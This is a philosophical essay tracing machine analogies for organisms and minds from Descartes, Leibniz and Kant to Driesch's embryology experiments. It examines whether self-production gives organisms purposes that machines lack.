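# Machine analogies for minds and organisms and their limits, from Kant to modern cognitive science

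## What is compared: machines, organisms and purposes

A machine analogy explains a living thing or a mind by comparing it to a device that people build and understand. Such comparisons go back to antiquity, but they became more important in the seventeenth century, when René Descartes proposed that animals and human bodies simply are very intricate machines. The favoured device has changed with technology. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, lists the clock for the seventeenth century, the steam engine for the eighteenth, the chemical factory for the nineteenth and the computer for the twentieth.

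Objections to the machine comparison are nearly as old as the comparison itself. Since Immanuel Kant made the argument in 1790, critics have mostly argued that living things make and maintain themselves and seem to have purposes of their own, while a machine gets both its parts and its purposes from whoever built it. The debate began with animals and souls and now also concerns artificial systems. If the critics are right about why organisms have purposes, a program that pursues a target despite every obstacle may still have no goal of its own. Either some machines already have their own goals or organisms have none, if organisms are machines.

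### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that organisms are machines can mean three different things. It may mean only that organisms obey physical law, so that no special force of life moves their molecules. It may mean that biologists can explain what an organism does by finding its parts and working out how they act on one another, as physiologists explain the circulation through the heart, the vessels and the valves in the veins. Or it may mean that organisms and artefacts are the same kind of thing, and differ as a pocket watch differs from a cathedral clock. This last view is much stronger and is called the machine conception of the organism.

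The claims about law and explanation can both be true even if the machine conception is false. A river obeys physical law, and a hydrologist can explain a flood from rain, slope and soil, but nobody takes the river for a machine. Nicholson, who rejects the machine conception, grants that organisms and machines are both bounded physical systems that turn energy into work, have differentiated parts whose causal relations can be mapped, and operate in a coordinated way towards ends. He adds that biologists can explain something by its mechanism without accepting that the organism is a machine. In *Organism and Mechanism* (2010), he complained that philosophers use the word "mechanism" for three distinct notions and confuse them.

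Showing that the chemistry of a cell is ordinary chemistry supports the claim about physical law but does not support the machine conception. A critic of the machine conception therefore need not believe in life forces. People can also use the comparison as a tool without settling the matter. A surgeon, for example, can treat the heart as a pump without holding any view about what kind of thing a patient is.

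### Functions, goals and whose they are

The function of a thing is what it is for. Nicholson contrasts two examples from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which benefits only the elephant. The pump in an air conditioner circulates coolant, which helps the air conditioner work, and this in turn benefits its owner. Nicholson concludes that a machine has a function as a whole, whereas only the parts of an organism do. He makes an exception for domestic animals and crops, since people have put them to use.

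A goal is a state towards which a system's behaviour tends. Behaviour counts as goal-directed when it reaches or keeps that state from different starting points and in spite of disturbances. Take a thermostat set to 20 degrees. It registers the temperature of the room, switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough. Open a window and the heating runs for longer; start from 10 degrees or from 18 and the room ends up in much the same condition. (Engineers call this negative feedback: the measured gap between the actual state and the target drives a correction that shrinks the gap.)

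A bacterium such as *E. coli*, in water containing a little sugar, swims in fairly straight runs. Between runs it tumbles and comes out pointing in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising along its path, so runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it, and over many runs the cell drifts towards the sugar. If the sugar is moved, the drift changes direction. Under the behavioural definition, the bacterium and the thermostat have the same status.

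A thermostat and a bacterium swimming towards sugar differ in where their goals come from and whom those goals serve. A householder sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, but it would hold the room at 15 equally well, and neither temperature benefits the thermostat. This is extrinsic purposiveness, in which a system serves an end set by something outside it, as a watch serves its owner. The bacterium uses the sugar to run and rebuild the membrane, enzymes and swimming apparatus that brought it to the sugar, and nobody set this goal for it. Those who credit it with intrinsic purposiveness mean that its organisation serves its own ends.

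To support the contrast, Nicholson points out that a thermostat continues to exist when someone switches it off, whereas an organism that stops operating falls apart. This is broadly right, but he states it too strongly. Some bacteria form spores that can lie dormant for years with almost no metabolism and then revive. A defender can reply that earlier living activity built the spore and that it will eventually decay if it never revives. But a switched-off thermostat will eventually corrode too, so the observation alone proves less than Nicholson wants, and the contrast has to rest on who does the building and repairing.

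The distinction between as-if and genuine goals cuts across the earlier ones. An as-if goal is one that an observer ascribes to a system because doing so helps predict its behaviour, without claiming that the system really has it. In this sense, people say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees. A genuine goal belongs to the system itself, and philosophers disagree about what makes it so. It therefore takes an argument to show that a bacterium has goals in any sense that a thermostat doesn't. A sceptic can hold that the bacterium merely behaves as though it wanted sugar, because ancestors that behaved otherwise left fewer descendants. Others can hold that a goal may come from outside and still be genuine, as when a soldier adopts an order as his own.

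### The clockwork model

Kant was responding to a picture of the body that was already a century and a half old. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes sketched a physiology that relied only on matter in motion. He thought that the heart's heat thins and expands the blood, as in a still, and that this expansion forces the blood into the arteries. He explained nutrition as a kind of sieving, in which particles of blood lodge in different tissues depending on their shape and the size of the pores they meet. The most agitated particles reach the brain and form the "animal spirits", which flow like a very fine wind through the nerves into the muscles and move the limbs. Descartes saw no need for a soul in any of this, and gave the example of severed heads that go on moving and biting the earth. Much of the detail is wrong (the heart moves blood by contracting, not by heating it), but this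 form of explanation has lasted.

Descartes then went beyond explaining the body by its parts and causes. He wrote that anyone familiar with automata will regard the body as "a machine made by the hands of God", far better arranged than any machine that humans make. Nicholson reads this as a difference of degree, not kind, between the body and human-made machines, which makes it the machine conception in full. On this account the body still has a maker, and it is natural to conclude that its organs serve the maker's ends.

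Descartes argued that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape from the real animal, but that two tests would always expose a machine in human shape. One test is speech. A machine might ask what you want when touched in one place and cry out in pain when touched in another, but it could never arrange words in varied ways to answer whatever someone says to it, as even the dullest human being can. Descartes thought vocal organs did not explain the difference, since magpies and parrots have them and do not converse, while people born deaf and mute invent signs.

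The other test is general competence. A machine might do many things as well as we do or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would reveal that it acted from the arrangement of its organs and not from knowledge. Reason is a "universal instrument" that can be used on every occasion, whereas organs need a particular arrangement for each action. It is therefore "morally impossible", meaning practically impossible, for a machine to have enough different organs to cope with everything life brings. Descartes dismissed clever animals on the same grounds. He thought an animal that beats us at one task but fails at the rest has no more understanding than a clock, which also keeps time better than we do.

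Descartes's argument is about the number of mechanisms a machine would need, and it assumes that every kind of action needs its own. That was a reasonable assumption about clockwork. If a single mechanism could perform many different tasks, the assumption would fail, and so would the argument that such a machine is impossible. On the standard reading, Descartes's tests are meant to detect a faculty of reason. This reading commits him to the view that machines cannot imitate some human behaviour, and exposes him to the charge that he badly underrated them, even by the standards of his own century. *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bête Machine Doctrine* challenges that reading. The standard version has in any case aged poorly as a prediction, because language models now produce apt replies to most of what people type.

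Descartes exempted the human soul from the machine, holding that God had created it separately and joined it closely to the body. La Mettrie, a physician, rejected this exemption in his 1748 polemic *Man a Machine*, using largely medical evidence. He observes that opium, coffee, fever, hunger and old age all change the mind by changing the body. He also tells of a Swiss judge who was lenient when fasting but could send innocent men to the gallows after a big dinner. Such cases show that the mind depends on the body, which Descartes could have accepted because he thought the soul was closely joined to it. La Mettrie goes further by appealing to economy. He argues that since mind and body vary together so completely, there is no reason to count two things where there is manifestly one.

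La Mettrie also had an answer to the speech test. He proposed sending a large ape with an intelligent face, neither too young nor too old, to Johann Conrad Amman, who had taught deaf pupils to speak, read and write. La Mettrie expected that with proper training the ape would learn to talk and become "a little gentleman". He reported no trial, so this is a conjecture. The conjecture assumes that an animal without language differs from a person with it only in organisation and schooling.

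La Mettrie's machine also differs from a real watch, which someone has to wind. He wrote that the human body "winds its own springs" and that its watchmaker is the chyle, the fluid that the gut makes from food. This gave his opponents only a little of what they would later ask for, because a self-winding watch would still need someone to make its wheels.

La Mettrie used the automata of the French engineer Jacques de Vaucanson to show how far artifice might go. He observed that Vaucanson had needed more skill to make his mechanical flute player than his mechanical duck, and would need still more to make a talking man, which La Mettrie thought no one should now regard as impossible. The duck was a poor example because its digestion was faked. It ate grain and, after a short pause, excreted, and according to Nicholson, physiologists at the Académie des Sciences let it influence their debates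 about how digestion works. A Stanford University article on the work of the historian Jessica Riskin says that a careful observer worked out the trick in 1783. The grain stayed in a container at the base of the throat, and a separate container at the rear held artificial excrement, which someone loaded before each performance.

To the audience, what went into the duck and what came out looked roughly right, but nothing connected the two. Nicholson takes the case to show that very different means can produce the same behaviour, so a successful imitation does not establish that the machine works like the thing it imitates. This is correct but easy to overstate. The duck fooled people who watched a short show chosen by the exhibitor. Had someone fed it dyed grain, or kept feeding it until the rear container ran out, its behaviour alone would have exposed the trick. Nicholson himself accepts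 that behaviour is good evidence of purposiveness, though he denies that purposiveness consists in behaviour.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that looking inside a machine could never explain perception. In *Monadology*, which he began writing in 1714, he asks the reader to imagine a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a composite or a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* interprets the argument as meant to show that no material thing, including a brain, can have mental states. The argument covers more than consciousness, because Leibniz counts as a perception any state that represents many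 things in a single subject, including a great many we are unaware of.

The obvious reply is that the visitor is too close to the parts to see how they work together. Someone who wandered through a flour mill without knowing its plan might not see how it makes flour either, but only because of their own ignorance. Leibniz's defenders can answer that anyone who knows the mill's parts and their motions can work out that grain will become flour, while nobody can yet do the same for a perception. Whether that gap is permanent or reflects the present state of knowledge is still in dispute, and the thought experiment does not settle it. La Mettrie dismissed the simple substances, which Leibniz called monads, and complained that the Leibnizians had "spiritualized matter" when they should have made the soul material.

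Leibniz called living bodies machines but changed what the word meant. He held that a living body is a natural automaton, and that it surpasses every artificial one because it is a machine in all its parts. Fragments of a tooth from a brass wheel are just brass, and nothing about them indicates what the wheel was for. The parts of a living body, he thought, are themselves machines, and so are the parts of those parts, to infinity. He meant the infinity literally, and compared every drop of an animal's fluids to a pond full of fish, each of which contains ponds of its own. Biology has not borne this out. Cells have intricate working parts, but the nesting of machines within machines stops at molecules and atoms, and a carbon atom in a muscle is no different from one in a lump of coal. Leibniz's observation about the brass tooth still holds, because a piece of an artefact can show nothing of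 the whole it came from, which is usually not true of a piece of an animal.

Despite this difference, Leibniz attributed an animal's purposes to its soul, not its body. He wrote that souls act by final causes, that is, for the sake of ends, while bodies act by efficient causes, one motion producing the next, and that God has arranged for the two to agree. However deep the body's machinery goes, its movements only correspond to the soul's striving. When Kant compared an organism with a watch, he looked for the difference in the body itself, in the way its parts produce one another.

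## Kant's argument that an organism is not a mere machine

Kant's watch appears in the second half of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), after he sets aside a weaker kind of purpose. An ancient sea left sand behind when it withdrew from northern Europe, and pines grow well in sand. Snow protects crops from frost and lets people travel by sledge. Kant thinks it would be rash to conclude that the sea withdrew for the sake of the pines or that snow falls for the sake of sledges, because ordinary natural causes explain both without reference to who benefits. He also sees no reason why anyone has to live in the far north, so he does not conclude that the reindeer, sea animals and driftwood there exist to provide for people.

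Kreines (2005) identifies the principle behind these examples in *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck*, where *Naturzweck* means "natural purpose". To say that one thing is *for* another is to claim both that the second benefits and that this benefit helps explain why the first is there. Sand is good for pines, but that doesn't explain why the sand is there. Kant applies this demanding standard as strictly to living things as to sand.

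### How a tree produces itself

Things that people make easily meet the standard. Kant imagines a traveller in an apparently empty country who finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand. The traveller won't attribute it to the wind, the sea or passing animals, because any of them would be extremely unlikely to produce it. Someone must have had the idea of a hexagon and drawn one. The hexagon is therefore a purpose in Kant's sense, a thing whose concept helped to bring it about. Teufel, in *Kant and Teleology*, stresses that this definition concerns the concept that caused the thing, not what the thing will be useful for. He adds that Kant takes artefacts as his model.

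A tree is harder to explain because no person made it. Kant proposes that a natural purpose must be "cause and effect of itself", and he describes three ways in which a tree meets this condition.

A tree produces another tree of the same species, so the species is both cause and effect. The tree also produces itself as an individual by growing. Kant distinguishes this growth from mere accumulation, such as a snowdrift's, because the tree first converts the matter it absorbs into material of its own kind, which nothing outside the tree supplies. He thought human art could never rebuild such material from its elements. Chemists have since made many plant substances, which weakens that claim, but a growing tree still makes its own material.

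Lastly, the parts of a tree produce and preserve one another. A bud grafted onto another tree grows into a twig of the kind it came from, so one could regard every twig or leaf as a separate tree living off its host. But the leaves also keep the host alive, and a tree repeatedly stripped of its leaves will die. Kant mentions only in passing that when a plant loses a part on which its neighbours depend, the remaining parts can make up for the loss, though he ranks this among the most wonderful properties of organisms.

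Kant admits that "cause and effect of itself" is a loose phrase. It sounds impossible because causes ordinarily run one way. If a blow moves a ball, the ball's movement did not cause the blow. Kant finds a harmless circle in human affairs, where a house brings in rent and the rent was the reason for building the house. The circle is harmless because the owner thought of the rent before the house was built and received it afterward.

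Kant then sets two conditions on a natural purpose. One is that the parts are possible, in their existence and their form, only through their relation to the whole. Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, call this the design criterion, and a watch satisfies it. Kreines illustrates this with the watch's spring, whose metal and shape explain how it behaves without any mention of purposes. But a spring could have had a shape that made it squeak, or snap when wound, and this spring is in the watch because of what it does there.

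Kant calls a thing self-organising if its parts form a whole by shaping one another, without an outside agent working from a concept of the whole. Each part of an organism exists for the sake of the others and is also produced by them. The parts of a watch also exist for the sake of one another, but a watchmaker produced them all.

### What a watch cannot do

Kant spells out the difference in a list of things that a watch fails to do:

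1. One wheel does not produce another wheel.
2. One watch does not produce other watches by organising outside material.
3. A watch does not replace parts that it has lost.
4. It does not make good a defect in its original construction by adding what is missing.
5. It does not repair itself when it goes wrong.

Kant says we may expect all of this from organised nature. "Expect" is about the right strength, because the list can't serve as a test that every individual organism has to pass in full. A mule does not produce other mules, and a person who loses a finger does not grow another.

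According to Kant, the watch fails in these five ways because the cause that produced its parts lies outside it, in someone who had an idea of the whole. If an engineer designed a machine whose parts made and replaced one another, it would do what the list requires, but its organisation would still come from the engineer's plan. Kant had no such machine to consider, only things like watches and trees, where the mutual production of parts always goes together with the absence of an outside designer. He doesn't discuss which of the two should decide whether something is a mere machine.

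### Moving power and formative power

Kant also argues that a machine has only moving power, since its parts just pass motion to one another, while an organism has formative power as well. The organism communicates this power to materials that lack it and so organises them. A spring can move wheels but can't make them out of brass, whereas a tree makes water, air and minerals into leaves that feed it. In Kant's view, the capacity for movement alone cannot explain formative power.

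Kant first compares an organism's formative power to art, since organisms look designed, but he rejects the comparison because an artist stands outside the work, while nature organises itself. Life seems a closer analogy, and Nunez explains in *Kant on Vital Forces and the Analogy with Life* why Kant rejects it too. By life Kant means the ability to act on representations, as an animal does when it moves because it wants something. This is narrower than the biological sense of the word. Being organised and being alive are therefore different concepts for him, so comparing formative power with life makes a substantive claim about that power.

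The comparison fails in each version Kant considers. He holds that matter itself cannot be alive because it is inert and changes only when something external acts on it, while wanting and thinking are inner acts that do not take place in space. Another version adds a soul to the matter. If the soul only uses the body, this does not explain how the body grows and heals. If the soul builds the body, the organism no longer counts as a product of nature, because its builder is immaterial.

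Kant concludes that, strictly speaking, the organisation of nature resembles no kind of causality that we know. He names a formative power and describes what it does, but admits that he cannot say what it is. Some of his contemporaries proposed vital forces, modelled on Newton's forces, to explain how organisms form and move themselves. Nunez argues that formative power is something investigators presuppose when they study organisms, rather than another force of this kind, and that they cannot establish that it is part of the mechanical world.

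### Purpose as a rule for inquiry

Kant denies that anyone can know that organisms really are natural purposes. He treats the concept of a natural purpose as a regulative principle, a rule that guides inquiry without asserting how things are in themselves.

Kant's rule for judging organisms is that every part is both end and means, and nothing is in vain. Anatomists depend on this rule when they find an unfamiliar gland and ask what it is for, which helps them decide what to look at next. Kant thinks they can no more give it up than physicists can give up the principle that nothing happens by chance. He allows that skin, hair and bone may build up by purely mechanical laws, but he says we must still use the idea of purpose to judge whatever collects the right material, alters it and puts it in the right place.

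Kant argues that human beings, given the way their minds work, can make sense of certain things in nature only by thinking of a cause that acts by design. He distinguishes this from the stronger claim that those things are possible only through such a cause, which he does not assert. Even a complete account of purposes in nature, he says, would not prove that an intelligent creator exists.

Interpreters disagree about where the "as if" belongs. On the reading that Kreines attacks, organisms are natural purposes, and a natural purpose is just a thing whose parts *seem* to us to be there for the sake of the whole. Kreines argues that the parts of a natural purpose would really have to be there because of what they do, and that organisms only seem to us to be natural purposes. Parts that had come together by chance and happened to work well would look no different. I think Kreines has the stronger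 case, because Kant himself remarks that we do not know whether the concept of a natural purpose is empty. He could hardly have said that if "natural purpose" were simply his term for an organism.

### Why human beings think of design

Kant traces the need for purposes to a peculiarity of human understanding, which grasps a material whole by starting from its parts and working out what their forces make them do together. McLaughlin, in *Mechanical Explanation in the "Critique of the Teleological Power of Judgment"*, argues that this is the best candidate for what Kant means by mechanical explanation. It matches the way people at the time studied machines, by taking them apart and reassembling them to perform the same tasks. This method can explain a sandy beach, because the laws that govern the grains lead them to form the beach. But Kant says that nature, as mere mechanism, could have put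 itself together in a thousand other ways without hitting on the particular unity of a bird.

A bird that does not exist yet cannot cause the parts that will make it up. Human beings can think of a whole as determining its parts only if an *idea* of the whole comes first, as a plan comes before a house. Kant defines a purpose as a thing that comes about through the idea of it, and so we find ourselves thinking of the bird as though someone had designed it.

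Kant then asks his readers to conceive of a mind that grasps a whole directly and proceeds from it to the parts. Such a mind would not see the arrangement of a bird as a coincidence and would not need to think of design. Kant claims only that the idea of this mind contains no contradiction, not that such a mind exists. If the idea is consistent, our reliance on purposes may reflect how we think, and organisms may arise by mechanism after all. Kant can therefore say that it is absurd for human beings to hope for a Newton who will explain even a blade of grass by laws that no design has ordered, and also that it would be presumptuous to deny that nature contains a mechanism that produces it without design, although the two claims seem inconsistent.

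The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg objects that organisms can't be set apart by the failure of mechanical explanation, because such explanation also fails for watches. If it means explaining a whole from its parts, it can't explain how a watch is produced, since springs and wheels do not assemble themselves. McLaughlin replies that mechanism fails for a different reason in each case. The idea of the watch, in the watchmaker's mind, was a real cause of the watch, whereas the idea of the tree is only what Kant calls a ground of cognition, a mark by which we recognise the tree as a natural purpose.

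Kant seems to reverse the usual contrast between machines and organisms. Anyone can find out what a watch is for, because its maker can say, but nobody can verify a tree's purposiveness.

McLaughlin doubts that Kant can defend his whole position, which requires explanation from parts to whole to be binding on us without being a fact about nature. If it is merely the method that scientists have followed since the seventeenth century, it isn't binding. But if the structure of the mind imposes it on everything we experience, then organisms are built up from their parts like everything else, and a Newton of the blade of grass becomes "almost inevitable". McLaughlin uses Kant's other writings to try several solutions, but concludes that Kant doesn't supply what any of them needs. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the claim that purposes belong only to our way of judging depends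 on part-to-whole explanation being binding in the way Kant requires.

### How far mechanism should go

Kant still expects biologists to look for causes. In *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, the closing part of the book, he grants naturalists an unrestricted right to seek mechanical explanations of everything in nature. He denies only that mechanical explanations are enough on their own.

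Kant particularly praises comparative anatomy. He suspects a real kinship among animals because so many share a basic plan, with one part shortened here and another lengthened there. He extends the idea from human beings down to polyps, then to mosses and lichens, and finally to raw matter. In a footnote he imagines water animals that gradually turn into amphibians and, some generations later, into land animals. He calls this "a daring adventure of reason" and finds no contradiction in it, but says that experience offers no example. Even if it were true, he thinks, the naturalist would have to suppose that the common ancestor already had an organisation suited to producing them all, and so would only have postponed the explanation.

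Kant also holds that purposes alone explain nothing. If God shaped every embryo directly at conception, nobody could study reproduction as a natural process. For similar reasons, Kant prefers epigenesis, the theory that parents produce a new organism, to preformation, the theory that each organism has existed in miniature since the creation and merely unfolds. Epigenesis attributes more of an organism's formation to natural causes. Hybrids are also difficult to explain by preformation. Its defenders held that the male seed only nourished an existing embryo, but they had to grant the seed a formative power to explain why the offspring of two different kinds resembled both.

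Kant gives Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, who proposed a "formative drive" in organised matter, much of the credit for establishing epigenesis. He also agrees with Blumenbach that it is contrary to reason to suppose that lifeless matter first organised itself by mechanical laws. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier insistence that nobody can prove a mechanical origin impossible. Perhaps he means only that human reason cannot make sense of such an origin, which would make the two views consistent, but his wording is stronger.

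### What the argument does not settle about machines

Kant's text gives less support than it may appear to for the argument that machines have no goals of their own because they do not produce themselves.

Kant holds that we must judge organisms as if they were natural purposes, but he does not assert that they objectively have purposes. He therefore gives no support to a critic who says that a bacterium has genuine goals while a thermostat has only as-if goals, because as far as human knowledge goes, the bacterium's purposes are as-if too.

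Being a natural purpose is also different from having a goal. Kant's tree is a natural purpose, if it is one, because its parts make and maintain one another. He says nothing about the tree aiming at anything. For Kant, acting for an end involves bringing something about by means of a representation of it. The watchmaker has a goal because she works from an idea of a watch, and her body's ability to heal its own cuts is irrelevant to this. The comparison between the tree and the watch doesn't settle whether a machine could act on a representation. Kant would have said that it couldn't, but on the separate ground that matter cannot think or desire, which would prevent a purely material animal from acting on a representation as much as a purely material robot.

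Anyone who uses Kant to deny that machines have goals must therefore also hold that self-production actually gives organisms purposes, regardless of how humans have to think about them. They must also hold that nothing can have goals of its own without producing itself.

### Two readings of Kant's legacy

Gambarotto and Nahas divide Kant's modern followers into two camps, only one of which can supply that premise. On the more common reading, the heuristic one, Kant made talk of purpose acceptable in science by turning it into a tool for finding mechanisms. The zoologist Ernst Haeckel thought that Kant had lacked only natural selection, and the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr said that Darwin had solved Kant's problem. Selection can explain, without a designer, why organs suit their functions, so biologists may speak of purposes as shorthand. This reading doesn't support the claim that organisms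 have real goals and machines don't.

Gambarotto and Nahas object that a heuristic is optional, whereas Kant thought that reason demands that we judge organisms by purposes. If biologists are free to do without the heuristic, they hardly need Kant's authority for using it. Some recent authors keep the stronger claim. They then have to explain what a demand of reason is, either by reviving Kant's theory of the mind or by showing empirically that people cannot think about organisms in any other way. Psychologists could at least test the empirical version, but an unavoidable way of thinking may still be mistaken, just as the moon still looks larger near the horizon to people who know that it isn't.

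Teufel reads the demand differently. He argues that nobody can observe what an organ is for, but that an organ would not be an organ if we did not already think of it in functional terms. On this reading, Kant does not reduce purposes to ordinary causes, add a special purposive cause to nature, or dismiss purposes as useful fictions. Teufel's argument is a good reason to think that biologists can't simply drop the idea of function, but it doesn't separate organisms from machines, because a carburettor is also a carburettor only to someone who thinks of it in functional terms.

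The naturalistic reading takes intrinsic purposiveness to be a real feature of organisms, which Kant glimpsed but declined to attribute to nature. Friedrich Schelling was already arguing in 1797 that organisms appear purposive because they are, and G. W. F. Hegel counted the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purposiveness among Kant's great services to philosophy. The reading's modern defenders attribute Kant's caution to the physics of his day, in which one thing always acts on another from outside, and some have built theories of self-maintenance to replace it. They accept that Darwin dealt with the design criterion but argue that he left the self-organisation criterion untouched, since natural selection can only work on things that already maintain themselves and reproduce with variations.

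Gambarotto and Nahas think this minority view deserves more attention, while granting that both camps depart from Kant. The naturalistic camp departs further, because it claims knowledge that he said nobody could have. It also has trouble saying which things have purposes. A candle flame maintains itself by vaporising the wax that feeds it and creating the air current that keeps it burning. If self-maintenance is enough for a purpose, the flame appears to have one, and some defenders of the view have accepted this in a minimal sense.

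A candle flame meets some of the items on Kant's list. It can light another flame, using wax that was never part of it, and it straightens again after a draught bends it. It fails the item about the watch's wheels because it has no distinct parts that produce one another. A Kantian could therefore exclude flames by insisting on the mutual production of parts, which Kant already required of a natural purpose.

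## Embryos that regulate themselves and the defeat of vitalism

Blumenbach, a contemporary of Kant, cut up *Hydra*, a small freshwater polyp, and found that it grew back what he had removed. He inferred that living matter has a "formative drive" to take on its proper form and to restore it after injury. Kant admired this idea, but Blumenbach admitted that the name only labelled a power known by its effects and did not explain it. Other vitalists, who held that a special force or agent acts only in living things, defended themselves by pointing out that Newton had not explained what gravity was either. But astronomers could use Newton's law to calculate the pull between any two bodies and check the result, whereas the vitalists could not agree on how many forces there were, and Nicholson counts five in Blumenbach's work alone.

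Embryos were just as much a problem for mechanists, who thought animals were machines. Nicholson explains that they had to resort to preformation, the theory that Kant rejected, because machines do not assemble themselves.

Nicholson draws on historians who have discredited the popular story that the chemist Friedrich Wöhler refuted vitalism in 1828 by making urea, a component of urine, in the laboratory. Most chemists of the time expected such syntheses to succeed, and Wöhler himself believed in a vital force. The chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius thought that chemistry could describe how a body runs but never how it forms. The embryo's development therefore mattered most to vitalists, and in the 1880s biologists began to test rival theories of it by experiment.

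### Roux's frogs and Driesch's sea urchins

In 1885 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux proposed that a fertilised egg contains the hereditary material for the whole body, and that each division gives the daughter cells different portions of it until a cell has only what it needs to become, say, muscle. *Developments in Embryology* reports that Roux tended to picture the egg as a complex machine whose parts go to the appropriate daughter cells. The embryo would then resemble a mosaic, with each part developing independently of its neighbours.

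Roux had some evidence for this. *Experimental Embryology* (1909) notes that half-formed embryos occur naturally and that injuries to an egg correspond to defects in the embryo. In about 80 per cent of a small sample of eggs, the first division also ran along the plane that later separates the animal's left side from its right.

If Roux was right, killing one cell of a two-cell embryo should leave the other with half the material, enough to make only half an animal. In 1888 he took two-cell frog embryos, pierced one cell of each with a hot needle, left the dead cell in place and let the other develop. The embryos were well formed on one side and disorganised on the other. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, Roux concluded that each cell's fate was already fixed at the two-cell stage.

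Hans Driesch, working at the marine station in Naples, expected to get the same result with sea urchins. Their eggs survive rough treatment, so he could shake two-cell embryos in water until the cells separated. At first an isolated cell did what Roux would have predicted. It divided as though its partner were still attached, forming a hemisphere of eight cells when a normal embryo would have had sixteen. By the evening of the first day it had about 200 cells, and the rim of the hemisphere had begun to bend inwards. The next morning a small, complete hollow sphere was swimming in the dish. Driesch still expected half a gut the day after, but the gut was whole, and the embryo became a small, complete larva.

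Driesch then found that a single cell from the four-cell stage could also form a whole larva, and so could three of the four together. In another experiment he pressed eggs between glass plates, so that the first eight cells lay in a flat sheet instead of two rings of four. This changed which nuclei lay next to each other, yet the larvae were normal. If each division had given each nucleus a different portion of the hereditary material, rearranging the nuclei should have produced a disordered animal. These experiments refuted Roux's theory as a general account of development.

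Roux's half-embryos turned out to depend on his method. Biologists later blamed the remains of the dead cell, which stayed in contact with the survivor and interfered with its development. The first two cells of a newt embryo, also an amphibian, each form a whole embryo when separated. The American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan repeated Roux's procedure on frogs and found that the survivor could form a whole embryo even beside the dead cell if he turned the egg over, which probably allowed its contents to rearrange.

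Some animals do develop more like mosaics. When the first two cells of a comb jelly are separated, each forms only half an animal. Driesch and Morgan cut material from one side of a comb jelly's egg before it divided, without harming the nucleus, and the larvae had the same defects as those grown from a single separated cell. In these animals, something outside the nucleus determines which parts of the egg form which parts of the body, whereas Roux had thought the nucleus did this.

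### Driesch's argument against machines

Driesch at first looked for physical influences that could explain his results. By 1899 he had decided that no such explanation was possible, and he argued as follows:

1. Any cell of the early embryo can form any part of the body, and its position in the whole determines which part it does form.
2. If an experimenter removes or rearranges cells, those that remain still form a complete animal with the right proportions.
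3. If a machine directed this process, meaning a particular arrangement of physical and chemical parts, then every group of cells able to form a whole animal would have to contain the complete machine.
4. No machine stays complete when someone divides it at will.
5. Therefore no machine directs development, and something else must do so.

Driesch called such an embryo a "harmonious equipotential system". It is equipotential because its cells all have the same powers, and harmonious because the cells use those powers to make a single well-proportioned body. He acknowledged that he was arguing by exclusion, so his conclusion depends on his list of possible machines being complete.

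He also overstated how flexible embryos are. Hans Spemann and others showed that cells can form any part of the body only early on, and that their fates are fixed at about the time the embryo folds itself into layers. Even a sea urchin's egg has two ends that differ. Its first two divisions run from one end to the other, like cuts that quarter an apple through the core, so each of the first four cells receives material from both ends. This makes it less surprising that one of those cells can develop into a complete embryo.

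The more serious fault is Driesch's idea of a machine. Like Descartes, who thought a machine would need a separate organ for every kind of action, he imagined a machine as a set of different parts, each with one fixed job. He asked, "how could a machine be divided innumerable times and yet remain what it was?" It could if every part carried a copy of what the whole needs. Mathematicians later worked out how a machine might copy itself as well. A cell copies its entire genome before it divides, so an isolated sea urchin cell has a full set of genes. But having a full set of genes does not explain how cells with identical genes take on different roles.

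Driesch came close to the explanation when he compared the cells that build the larva's skeleton to workmen building a bridge. Each workman can do any job, so the crew finishes the bridge even if some of them fall ill. Driesch doubted that anyone would call such a crew a machine. But the crew succeeds because the men can see what the others are doing and fill the gaps. Embryonic cells can coordinate too, by releasing chemicals that other cells respond to.

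### How cells fit a pattern to the space available

In a simple model, the cell at the left end of a row releases a chemical signal that weakens with distance. Cells that receive a strong signal form the front of the animal, a moderate signal the middle, and a weak signal the rear. Any cell can form any part, as Driesch required, and its position determines which. If an experimenter removes the right half of the row and the signal fades at the same rate as before, the remaining cells form only half an animal, with a front and some of the middle but no rear. They can form a small whole animal only if the signal now fades over a shorter distance.

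In 2010, Danny Ben-Zvi and Naama Barkai proposed a mechanism for this called expansion-repression. Cells that receive little of the signal make a second substance, the expander, which spreads along the row and helps the signal travel further, for example by slowing its breakdown. Once the signal at the far end is strong enough, it stops the cells there from making more expander, and the signal's range stops growing. In a short row this happens early, when there is little expander, so the signal still fades steeply and the front, middle and rear keep roughly their usual proportions. In the developing wing of the fruit fly, a protein called Pentagone behaves much as the expander should.

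Sea urchins need not use this mechanism, and it does not explain everything Driesch saw. If someone removed the half of the row containing the signal's source, for instance, the other half would have to establish a new one. But Driesch claimed no arrangement of physical and chemical agents could explain his results. The expansion-repression model has no part that holds a plan of the animal, yet it adjusts the pattern to the number of cells. His experiments rule out a machine with fixed parts, but not a physical system whose parts respond to one another.

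### Entelechy and its critics

Driesch thought that an agent must direct development, and he called it *entelechy*, a term he borrowed from Aristotle. In his account, entelechy selects which of the cells' many possible fates become actual and holds back the rest, but it does not build the embryo. He held that it is not in space or time and is not a mind.

The most damaging criticism came from the zoologist H. S. Jennings, who objected in 1918 that Driesch had merely moved the complexity of development into the entelechy, where it needed explaining just as much. An agent that restores whatever is missing must somehow register what is missing, and Driesch did not explain how. Other critics asked why a salamander's entelechy could regrow a leg when a human's could not.

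Ralph Lillie, an American physiologist, argued in 1914 that the entelechy would break the laws of physics because nothing can redirect molecules without doing work. His premise is slightly too strong, since a magnetic field can bend the path of a moving charge without doing any work on it. But the charge's change in momentum is balanced by an opposite change elsewhere in the physical system. An entelechy outside space has no momentum to exchange, so it would still violate conservation of momentum.

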